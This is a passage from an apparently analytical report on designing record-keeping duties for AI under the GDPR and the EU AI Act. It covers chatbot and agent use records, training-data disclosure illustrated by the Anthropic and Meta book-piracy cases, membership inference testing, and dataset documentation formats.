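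In November 2021 the United Kingdom published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary template for describing an algorithmic tool, but few public bodies used it. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitting in a 2024 interview that the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough" the need for transparency. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments that year. By May 2025 it had published 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

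The total had reached 125 by April 2026. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This suggests that a mandate with a deadline works better than encouragement. But departments drew up the list themselves, so meeting the target does not show that the list was complete.

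The British standard also covers less than its name suggests. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records that a minister pointed to the standard when a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. The standard applies only to tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A chatbot that civil servants use to shorten their emails would normally fall outside it, so the register would normally leave out the kind of AI use that is hardest to list.

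### A program with one purpose

The Article 30 model suits the ranking program well. The shop bought the program for one purpose, which it knew beforehand. It knows whose data go in and who sees the results, and these facts change little from month to month. The shop will probably still need an Article 30 entry for the ranking after the reform, and it could use a few more lines to name the program, its vendor and the manager who reviews the rankings.

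An inspector could also check such an entry against the vendor's contract and its registration in the EU database, which should give the same purpose. If the shop writes that a manager reads every application, and the program logs which ones people open, the inspector can see whether anyone opened the 20 at the bottom. The clinic's transcription tool would be just as easy to describe. For tools like these, Article 30's main weakness is that it does not require firms to mention AI, which lawmakers could correct by adding one field.

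### One subscription, dozens of purposes

Suppose the shop also pays for a general-purpose chatbot that all 40 employees can use. After a few months, they use it for 36 different purposes, including these.

| Purpose | Personal data | What a mistake could lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating a supplier's assembly instructions | None | A customer puts a wardrobe together wrongly |
| Writing product descriptions | None | A wrong measurement on the website |
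| Answering complaints | Names, orders, sometimes an illness or a debt | A customer does not get a refund |
| Planning shifts | Names, hours, sick leave | An employee gets fewer hours |
| Ranking 60 applicants for a sales job | Applications | A good applicant does not get an interview |

If the shop kept one entry per tool, it could write "general assistant: writing, translating and analysing texts in all departments". The entry would take a few minutes to write and could stay accurate for years. But an inspector reading it would not learn that the shop uses a chatbot to rank applicants, which is the use they would most want to know about.

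With one entry per purpose, the shop needs 36 entries, which take nine hours at 15 minutes each. If employees drop three purposes and find three new ones every month, the new entries take another nine hours a year. At the Commission's rate of €29.40 an hour, the first year costs about €530, compared with the €14.70 a year that the Commission assumed for updating an Article 30 record. The shop could afford this, but it would spend most of the time recording uses like product descriptions, which no inspector needs to know about.

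The British government had the same problem. Its guidance calls for a record for each tool, but departments often use the same commercial model for different tasks. According to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), the government changed the template in 2024 to separate the information on models and datasets more clearly, so that the standard would work better for such models.

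The shop could instead record only the risky purposes, which might mean the last two or three rows of the table, but somebody would have to notice that a purpose is risky. When the shop buys a ranking program, the vendor should warn it in the instructions that the system is high-risk, but a sales manager who pastes 60 applications into a chatbot gets no such warning.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of that system. If the manager's request is such a change, the shop would have to produce the technical documentation for a system it did not build. The amended article requires the original provider to supply documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company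 can do this with a sentence in its terms of use. The shop would then need far more documentation to use a chatbot for an afternoon than to use a proper ranking program for a year, and it would have no right to the information it needs.

### Uses that the owner does not know about

The writer of a record can include only the uses they know of, and employees often do not mention theirs. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Almost half of the employees surveyed admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half had hidden their use of it. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, 78% of people who used AI at work had brought their own tools, as had 80% of those at small and medium-sized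 companies.

Many employers had no rules on AI at the time, so employees who brought their own tools were not necessarily breaking any. Both surveys are also fairly old for a subject that changes so fast, and employees whose firms have since bought a subscription may have less reason to use private accounts. Microsoft sells those subscriptions and KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so both gain if employers worry about undeclared use. Still, even if only one in ten employees used AI without declaring it, the furniture shop would have four such employees.

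If employees use the shop's subscription, the owner can at least see who has an account. When an employee uses a private account on a private phone, the shop has no record of it and no contract with the company that receives the data. The Dutch court of audit avoided this difficulty by excluding AI that civil servants use on their own initiative from its count of 433 systems.

Article 30 records have always had gaps of this kind. Optimove's management, for example, said it had not known that its employees had a copy of Deezer's data. But copying a customer database takes access and some skill, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. A list of AI uses is therefore likely to have more gaps than a list of databases, even at a firm that keeps it carefully.

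### Agents that choose their own tools

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses its tools, such as a web search or the company's email, as it goes. Suppose the owner of the shop asks an agent to find a cheaper courier. The agent opens the order database to see what the shop ships, then uploads a sample of customers' addresses to the websites of three couriers, one of them in the United Kingdom, to get quotes.

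The owner knew the purpose in advance, but the kinds of data, the recipients and the transfer outside the EU, which belong under points (c) to (e) of Article 30(1), depended on the agent's choices. The next time, the agent might use parcel weights without addresses. The shop could describe each task afterwards, but nobody will want to do that for an agent that completes 50 tasks a day.

It is easier to record what the agent is allowed to do. The shop could write that the agent may read the order database but not the personnel files, and may send data only to certain companies. That entry stays correct until someone changes the permissions, and a log can record what the agent did within them. An inspector would need both the entry and the log, but the AI Act does not require a log here, because finding a courier is not a high-risk use and the 2026 amendments left Article 12, the logging rule,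 unchanged.

Recorded permissions are also less informative the broader they are. An agent that has to ask before opening each file saves little work, so many firms will be tempted to grant it access to everything. The entry "May read all company files and use the internet" would then be accurate, but it would cover almost any use.

### Who knows what, and who has to share it

Even a careful deployer cannot document the whole system, since the shop has seen neither the training data nor the ranking company's tests. The model's developer knows little about how it is used. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the requests, but it cannot tell from a request to compare two applications whether a shop will reject someone because of the answer.

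Under the GDPR, a contract connects the parties that hold different facts. When the shop hires a payroll bureau, Article 28 requires a contract that states the subject, duration and purpose of the processing and the kinds of data and people involved. The bureau may act only on the shop's documented instructions. It needs permission to use subcontractors and must bind them to the same obligations. It must also allow audits, delete or return the data when the service ends, and help the shop answer people who ask for their data. Together with the two firms' records, the contract lets an inspector trace the data starting from either firm.

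A business subscription to a chatbot usually also comes with such a contract, because the vendor processes whatever personal data employees type in. But the contract is typically the same for every customer, so its stated purpose will be something like "providing the service". It also doesn't cover training. The vendor trained its model for its own reasons before the shop became a customer, and the shop has no right to audit that work.

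The AI Act has a comparable rule for part of the chain. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking this rule. But the agreement is meant to help the company that sells the ranking program. It need not require anyone to tell the developer which shops use the program, or to tell the shop how the developer trained the model.

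| | GDPR contract with a processor | AI Act agreement with a supplier | Model that anyone can download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Shop and payroll bureau | Ranking company and model developer | Often none beyond a standard licence |
| What the customer can learn | How the bureau handles the data | What it needs to comply with the Act | Whatever the developer publishes |
| What the supplier learns about the use | The purpose and the kinds of data and people | What the agreement specifies | Usually nothing |
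| Inspection by the customer | Audits | The technical access they agree on | Its own tests of the model |

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download the file and run it on their own computer without contacting the developer, who has no customer list and receives no logs. The developer can't learn much from download counts either, because one company may download the file ten times while another gets a copy from someone else.

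Article 25(4) does not solve this, because its exemption from the written agreement for suppliers of free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A company that builds a ranking program on a downloaded model therefore still needs an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The parties could perhaps treat the licence as the agreement, but every user gets the same licence, so it can hardly specify what this particular program requires. If the company downloaded a version that a third party had fine-tuned, it is also unclear who should sign.

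Open weights have an advantage for documentation as well. The ranking company can keep the exact file it used and let an inspector test it years later, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers may replace it without telling anyone. The company can also record which file it installed and for what purpose. An authority investigating the ranking program could then trace the model back to its developer. But if the developer discovers a serious fault, it cannot identify the companies that use the model. It can only post a warning on the download page and hope they see it.

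## Who reads the records, and can they be checked?

An inspector can check a small shop's record of processing in a day or so, because the shop keeps the relevant information in a few systems and employs the people who know them. To check a record of training data, an inspector needs access to the developer's files and software to search them. Few readers have that access, and some of the most detailed public information about what data large developers used for training has come from lawsuits by authors.

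### What each reader can do

The European Commission expects the public training-data summary to serve rightsholders, people whose data a developer collected, companies that build on the model, researchers, and users who want to know whether their data trained it. Regulators can also demand the confidential file. These readers have very different evidence to check the documents against.

| Reader | What they can compare the document with | What they can do about an error |
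| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | The developer's files, contracts and staff | Order a correction, fine the developer |
| Novelist or website owner | Their own works or web address | Ask the developer, complain, sue |
| Company that builds on the model | Its own tests of the model | Complain, change supplier |
| Researcher | Other developers' documents | Publish a comparison |

Outsiders can rarely tell when a field is false, though they can see when it is empty or vague. If a developer writes "licensed books" but used pirated ones, someone has to look at the files or talk to the staff to find out. Blankvoort and colleagues graded public summaries partly on correctness but had little to check them against.

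Customers are in a better position than novelists because they can test the model every day, threaten to leave, and report to the AI Office through their own channel. But they care mainly about whether the model works, and it may work very well even if it was trained on pirated novels.

### Would publication give away trade secrets?

Developers object that competitors would learn from a detailed public record, and evidence from the book authors' case against Anthropic supports them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic's engineers picked different sets of books from a large library, tried using more books and fewer, and compared the resulting models. A competitor that read a record of the final mixture would benefit from these experiments without running them.

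The objection is stronger for the proportions of a mixture than for the names of its sources. The Commission's template roughly follows this distinction, requiring the names of some sources but not the exact mix. Meta did nearly the reverse for Llama 3. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the company disclosed a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These shares are rough, but they would be more useful to a competitor than to a novelist.

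Developers also used to publish more about their training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on security research, lists what they disclosed about well-known models. OpenAI named Common Crawl, Wikipedia and several other collections for GPT-3 in 2020, but mentioned only licensed, created and publicly available sources for GPT-4 in 2023. The market was much smaller in 2020 and a good data mixture was worth less, so the earlier openness does not prove that the secrecy is unnecessary.

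Courts can test such claims. According to the *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a party that wanted to black out part of a filing had to support its reasons and explain why fewer redactions would not do. The court could reject an unreasonable request entirely. In the same court's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025), issued in a case that authors brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called Meta's request for redactions "preposterous". He found that only one item in the briefs, the title of a document, might deserve protection, and concluded that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity. But he was ruling on legal briefs, and a full list of datasets might contain more genuine secrets.

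Confidential access avoids most of the problem of exposing sensitive information to competitors. US courts commonly let companies restrict their most sensitive documents to the other side's lawyers, and the AI Act lets regulators read a file that competitors never see. A published summary can then cover the rest. However, only the regulator can discover a false entry in the confidential file, so detection depends on whether it checks.

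### How an inspector checks an ordinary record

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information, carry out audits and enter a firm's premises. An inspector can use these powers to check the lamp shop's record, but they work less well for checking an AI developer's.

| Check | Lamp shop | Developer of a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | The bookkeeper explains who receives the payroll data | Engineers explain where they got the books |
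| Contracts | The mailing company's contract shows where it stores addresses | Licences cover only licensed data |
| Systems | The order database shows whether the shop deletes old orders | Software has to search trillions of tokens |
| Complaints | A former subscriber still gets the newsletter | An author seldom knows that a developer copied her book |

Interviews are the easiest of these to use on a developer. The Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Asking for contracts can help even when they don't exist. Meta gave up negotiating with publishers in 2023, so an inspector who asked to see its licences for books would probably have found very few.

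Large training datasets are too long for anyone to read in full. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, which would take one person more than 11,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. An inspector can instead read a random sample. If a source supplied 0.1% of the text, a sample of 3,000 passages has about a 95% chance of including at least one from it. That would be enough to notice a large pirate library. But a novel of 130,000 tokens makes up only about one part in 15 million, so the inspector would have to search for it by its title or text.

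A search proves little if the developer has removed the relevant data from the copy it supplies, which only requires leaving out a folder. The lamp shop could also show an inspector a false database, but that would be harder because it would have to invent thousands of orders that match its bank statements.

### Do regulators have the staff?

The AI Office unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had 36 people in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). McNeil reports that the Commission announced 38 additional staff three days later, though it is unclear how the two numbers overlap. The Dublin researchers' list of published and missing summaries covers 126 models, which is three or four per person for a team of 36 and fewer than two for a team of 74.

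The current staff might be enough to read every summary and send questions, but not to search every dataset, especially since the same people also handle safety incidents. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders expects enforcement to rely on complaints until the team grows. Complaints may work better here than under Article 30, because a rightsholder can at least read a public summary and object that it is too vague.

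### What the authors' lawsuits revealed

In US lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff before trial, a process called discovery. Two California cases show what discovery can uncover about training data.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to the June 2025 order, a co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021. The company downloaded another two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Anthropic knew the books were pirated. It later became less keen to train on them "for legal reasons" but kept them, and it spent many millions of dollars on printed books to scan.

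The Authors Guild, which represents writers and so has an interest in the case, calls the downloads a "stunning revelation" in its *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. This suggests that Anthropic had not made public the full extent of the downloads.

Anthropic could have described these books in detail. It had catalogues with titles and authors for the two larger pirate collections and made its own for the scanned books. Before downloading from the Mirror in July 2022, engineers compared its catalogue with the books they already had, and they then took only the missing ones, according to the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Anthropic also had a spreadsheet of the mixtures it used for different models. But it said it couldn't count how many times it had copied each book, so a record of titles would have been much easier to produce than a record of every copy.

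Published documentation can become less informative over time, as Meta's did. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (2023) gave each source's share of the training data and named Books3. In July, *Llama 2* (2023) described only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The court's judgment in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) shows that Llama 2 was also trained on Books3, which readers could not have learned from the second paper.

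The judgment also says that Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether its contents were useful for training, and discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Many publishers did not hold the necessary rights, and some did not reply. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen books. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger collection of pirate libraries. The documentation for Llama 3.3, however, mentions only "publicly available online sources" (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025), which arguably includes pirate libraries.

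Discovery is a slow and unreliable substitute for a record. Anthropic's first downloads emerged in court more than four years later. According to the *Order* that let the authors amend their complaint against Meta, an early reference indicated that the company was not using file-sharing networks to download the books. Meta later accepted that it had used them. Discovery also requires someone with enough evidence and money to sue. Most European courts offer much narrower access to an opponent's documents, so a European author has more to gain from a compulsory record.

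### Testing the finished model

An outsider without access to the files can use a membership inference test to try to determine whether a given text was in the training data. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to give a higher probability to each next word in text they were trained on. But they also give high probabilities to the words of a standard pancake recipe, even if that particular page was not in the training data.

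More reliable tests compare the model with reference models, some trained with the text and some without. Training these reference models takes a lot of computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to a billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. Llama 2 was trained on about 100 times as much text. Tests without reference models need less computing power, but the researchers describe these tests' success as close to arbitrary.

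Even a test with low error rates can mislead. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 books with a test that detects 30% of the books a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Books the developer used | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 77% |

The publisher doesn't know which row it is in. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual error rates are averages and guarantee nothing about any single text. It proposes controlling the share of wrong flags among all the flagged texts. A publisher could use the flagged set to show that a developer had probably copied many of its books, but a novelist still could not be sure that hers was copied.

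The error rates are uncertain. Measuring how often a test wrongly flags a book requires a comparable model that was not trained on that book, and outsiders cannot build one at the scale of a large commercial model. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and two colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025).

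Another approach is to make the model repeat a text. In the Meta case, everyone knew that the authors' books were in the training data, so the experts' attempts show how well this works. Meta's expert could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. In 60% of tests, the authors' expert got 50 from the model most prone to repetition. Judge Chhabria considered this too little to harm sales, but it is stronger as evidence of training, since 50 words in the right order are unlikely to be a coincidence. The model might still have learned them from a review that quoted the book. Meta had trained its models not to repeat such text, so a failed attempt does not show that a developer left the book out.

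No test of this kind can determine where a copy came from. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* was in all three of Anthropic's pirate collections and among the books it bought and scanned. The text was the same in every copy, but the court accepted only the scanned copy as a lawful part of Anthropic's library. Outsiders could learn which copies Anthropic had only from its files or staff.

### Proving what went into training

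Researchers have proposed ways for developers to prove what they trained on. In one, proof of learning, the developer saves the model's state at many points during training and records which data came after each save. A checker then repeats a few of the steps and sees whether the results match, as *OVIG* (2026) explains. The checker needs the data and suitable hardware.

Cryptography could let an auditor check a training dataset without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. First, the developer publishes short codes that fix the exact dataset and model, along with a mathematical proof that training on that dataset produced that model. Later, an auditor can ask, for example, whether the dataset contains a certain novel, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct. The developer reveals nothing else and cannot swap in a cleaner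 dataset after publishing the codes.

Such proofs would answer much of the trade-secret objection if they took much less computation. *OVIG* describes them as computationally demanding and hard to use for the routine training of large models, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some versions work only for tiny models. Special chips that certify what they have run are faster, but the checker has to trust that nobody has broken into the hardware.

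*Training Witnesses* also proposes a method to prove that a developer did not use certain data, which ordinary statistical tests usually cannot do. This would help an honest developer facing a false accusation. But such a proof covers only exact data, so a developer that had another model paraphrase a novel and trained on the paraphrase could truthfully prove that the original text was not in the dataset. Even a perfect proof would not correct a misleading licence like the one on Books3.

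### Why a frank record is risky

The lamp shop has little reason to be vague about payroll, because paying staff is legal and nobody will sue over it. But a developer that writes "LibGen, five million books" in its records creates evidence for a lawsuit against itself. In a document that Meta wanted to keep secret, an employee warned that news of the company's using LibGen "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators".

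Book authors sued Meta in July 2023, the same month it published the Llama 2 paper, which didn't name its training data sources as the first Llama paper had. The lawsuit may not explain the change, since OpenAI had already become vaguer about its data with GPT-4 in March. But other developers could see that Meta had named Books3 and was now in court over it.

Keeping the record confidential does not remove this risk. The regulator has to keep its copy secret, but the authors' lawyers can demand the developer's copy in discovery. Anthropic handed over its spreadsheet of mixtures, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were left in dispute over it.

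A duty to record copyright information could also encourage developers to destroy it. Authors suing Meta alleged that an employee had removed copyright information from the LibGen books to conceal infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). The court ruled for Meta on the related claim. Removing such information, whatever the reason, would make it harder for an inspector to tell whose books were in the files.

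### Would penalties, whistleblowers, audits or a safe harbour help?

Punishing omissions is the simplest remedy, but the AI Act's fines can be too small to deter them. The fines, of up to 3% of turnover, also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Anthropic's annual revenue was over $1 billion at the time of the June 2025 order. A 3% fine on $1 billion would be $30 million, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was 50 times as much. A company that expected such a claim if it recorded the books would save money by omitting them and paying the fine. The maximum fine would match the settlement only at a turnover of $50 billion.

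Penalties also work only if the rules specify clearly what developers must disclose. A developer that leaves out a required list of websites has plainly broken the rule, but one that writes "publicly available books" where the form requires a general description may have complied.

Courts can also penalize developers for withholding information. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had more information about what it copied than it had given the court, and that gaps in the evidence would count against the company. That rule is sensible because only the developer can fill the gaps. He still ruled that training on the books was lawful, so Anthropic won that part of the case despite withholding the information.

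Whistleblowers could reveal a false record to the AI Office without a lawsuit. Many people may know the facts. "Hundreds of engineers" could access Anthropic's library, according to the part of the court's order reprinted in HackerNoon's *Judge Rules Anthropic's Use of Books for AI Training Was Legal*. But an engineer can report a false entry only if she has seen it, and a confidential file, unlike a public summary, may never leave the legal department. European laws against dismissing whistleblowers may also offer little protection to someone who works in San Francisco.

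An outside auditor could compare the record with the files and publish only a verdict, which would protect trade secrets. Outside experts already test models for safety, and Euractiv reports that the Commission has asked developers how much access they give these experts. Checking the training data would be a different job from testing a model. The developer would probably choose and pay the auditor, and a critical audit report would be as useful to an opposing lawyer as a frank record.

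A safe harbour is a legal promise that a firm will not face legal consequences for what it truthfully discloses. It most directly addresses developers' reason for being vague, but a broad one would let a developer copy a million books, list them honestly and prevent their authors from using the list in court. A narrower version could reduce only the regulator's fines for developers that report their own mistakes. That would be fairer to authors but leave developers exposed to the lawsuits they fear most. A European safe harbour also would not bind a court in California, and no law can protect a company from the bad publicity that worried Meta's employee.

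## How could a record-keeping duty for AI be designed?

Lawmakers designing a record-keeping duty for AI modelled on Article 30 would have to decide who must keep a record, what it must contain, how organisations should produce it and when they should update it. The AI Act has already settled some of these points, though mostly for developers.

### Who should keep a record?

Suppose a 30-person laboratory trains a very capable language model, using 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and sells access to it. A retailer with 2,000 employees buys a chatbot that answers customers' questions about opening hours and returns. Outsiders have far more reason to ask about the laboratory's training data than about the retailer's chatbot, so a good threshold would cover the laboratory and exempt the retailer.

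| Who must keep a record | Laboratory | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms with at least 1,000 employees | Exempt | Covered |
| Firms with a turnover above €150 million | Exempt until its sales grow | Probably covered |
| Firms that train a model with more than 10²³ operations | Covered | Exempt |
| Firms with a high-risk use | Unclear, because its customers choose the uses | Exempt, unless employees find riskier uses for the chatbot |

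A threshold based on headcount gives the wrong result in both cases. Turnover is a better guide to what a firm can afford, but a laboratory can train a model with investors' money long before it has much turnover.

Training compute gets both right, and it can also be used to estimate cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent, the laboratory's training run costs about €28 million. A full-time employee documenting the data, at €100,000 a year, would add less than half a percent. The number of models is also manageable. When the Commission published its threshold of 10²³ operations in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

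But compute doesn't measure how a model is used. If the retailer starts ranking job applicants with its chatbot, it still hasn't trained anything. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges this problem for the higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission must adjust that figure when technology changes.

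A risk-based threshold would cover the retailer's ranking of applicants but not its opening hours. However, the firm would have to assess its own risk, and the Dutch court of audit noted that organisations have an incentive to assess it as low.

It therefore makes sense to base the duty on compute for developers and on risk for deployers, while a firm's size could determine how long its form is. The AI Act comes fairly close to this combination, but it does not require most private deployers to list their uses, even high-risk ones.

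### Relief for small firms in the AI Act

The AI Act makes documentation easier for small firms but seldom exempts them. Small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems may supply simplified technical documentation, but it must still cover every element on the Act's list. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to extend this option to small mid-caps. The Commission must create a form for the simplified documentation, and notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before they go on sale, must accept it.

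The AI Act defines small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees, while the reformed GDPR sets the limit at 1,000, so a firm with 900 employees will be a small mid-cap under the GDPR but a large company under the AI Act.

Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design and testing. All providers may scale this system to their size. Only small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises may simplify parts of it further. A 30-person firm would lose this option if a large technology company owned 30% of it.

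The amendments also lower the maximum fines for small mid-caps. For most breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the limit is now the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million.

Recital 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, says that small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than smaller firms but struggle with similar administrative burdens. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the trade association ACT, lists the extension among the changes ACT had requested because its members considered the high-risk duties disproportionate.

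The simplified form does not help the 30-person laboratory with its general-purpose model. Because training the model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but not on the grounds that it has only 30 employees.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

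Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company above the limit documents only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one presumably does too, and the company must also notify the Commission, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

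If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, it must use a third of 10²³ operations as the limit, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that spends 10²³ operations on modifying the model in the example is therefore well below the limit if it knows the original figure, but at about three times the limit if it has to use the default. Developers that publish their training compute can save their customers some paperwork.

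The rule keeps documentation manageable but misses important changes that take little computing power. A hospital group could fine-tune a model on 50,000 patients' letters and stay far below the limit. It would still have to record its use of the letters under Article 30, but an engineering firm that fine-tuned a model on 50,000 anonymous bridge reports might not have to record anything.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

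### One form or several layers?

The AI Act already requires separate documents for authorities, for companies that build on a model, and for the public. A lawmaker could add another layer, a manifest listing every file or page in the training data. The manifest would stay with the developer, where an inspector could search it. For the company in Lyon, which trained its model on 10 million web pages, the layers might look like this.

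| Layer | Reader | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary, two pages | Anyone | Languages, months of collection, number of pages, main websites |
| File, about 40 pages | Authority, on request | Filters, pages removed at each step, contracts, tests |
| Manifest, 10 million lines | Inspector, at the company | Address, date and digital fingerprint of each page |

Layers are useful mainly because someone can check one against another. If the summary gives 10 million pages and the manifest has 14 million lines, the company has to explain the difference. An author's complaint about the summary could also lead an inspector to search the manifest for her website. However, several documents take more work, and they may contradict each other by accident unless the company produces them all from the same data. A manifest is also the kind of frank record that opposing lawyers would ask for.

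A single form is cheaper and suits an organisation with little to describe, such as the furniture shop, which does not need a public summary of how it uses a chatbot. For a large developer, though, one form would have to be short enough for a novelist to read and detailed enough for an inspector to use. The same compromise made the old notifications vague.

Cybersecurity agencies have proposed extending the software bill of materials to AI. This is a list of a program's components, kept so that customers can check whether their program contains a component found to be faulty. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of such a list for AI, in addition to those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects to adapt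 the document as AI changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Letting the pipeline write the record

A data pipeline is a series of programs, each working on the output of the one before. In Lyon, one program might download 14 million pages, a second discard 2.5 million with no useful text, and a third remove 1.5 million duplicates, leaving 10 million. If each program records what it received, what it passed on, its own version and the date, the company can calculate most of the summary and the file from these records. When an engineer makes the filter stricter, the numbers in the next version change without anyone having to remember to update the form.

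An employee with a spreadsheet would have to ask the engineers for these numbers and ask again after every change. Manual records often lack detail even for ordinary data processing. *Toward Regulatory Compliance* (K C, Ghandiparsi et al., 2024) cites a review of 30 public organisations in which only seven described their processing activities and purposes in enough detail.

A person still has to write the parts of the record that cannot come from logs, such as why the company wanted Italian pages, and these parts are the most likely to be vague.

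### Formats for datasets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", named after the sheets that come with electronic components. The creator of a dataset answers questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) notes that datasheets are written for people, so they take a lot of work to produce and are hard to compare.

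Croissant, from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, puts similar information in a form that software can read. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, creator and licence, lists its files, and can include a fingerprint for each. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can also link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source, the processing steps, and the person or program responsible. If the creator has recorded a ban on commercial use in the right format, software can check it.

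MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant files and names Common Crawl as a user of the new version. The Open Data Institute puts the number at over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. But platforms generate many of these files automatically from the data, and software can't infer from a table of numbers who collected the data or why. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a licence and a web address but not the original source of the data. A valid Croissant file can therefore omit that source, as an Article 30 record can.

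Arda and colleagues compared 602 research papers about datasets with Croissant's 30 fields and found that the papers covered 64% of the fields on average. Nearly all named the dataset's creator, but fewer than a quarter gave the date of collection. The researchers then had AI models fill in the fields from the papers, and the best model scored 0.71 out of 1. Models can reduce the work of filling in the fields, but they cannot extract information that nobody recorded, such as a missing collection date.

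Outside pressure may fill more of the gaps in documentation. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made Croissant's fields on responsible use mandatory for dataset papers in 2026. In 2025, 16% of authors reported trouble with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data and generating the Croissant file.

SPDX began as a format for software bills of materials and is now an international standard. Volunteers extended it to AI (Suriyawongkul, Bennet and colleagues, 2025), and the SPDX AI Working Group maintains one profile for AI systems and another for datasets. Croissant suits someone who publishes a dataset, while SPDX suits a company that needs to list the model, the data and the ordinary software in one product. It is unclear how many companies use the AI profiles.

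### A common vocabulary for uses

Neither format helps a firm much in recording what it uses AI for. The Data Privacy Vocabulary helps more, because it gives standard names to purposes, kinds of data, recipients and other parts of a record of processing. Software can then match one firm's "marketing" with another's "advertising to customers".

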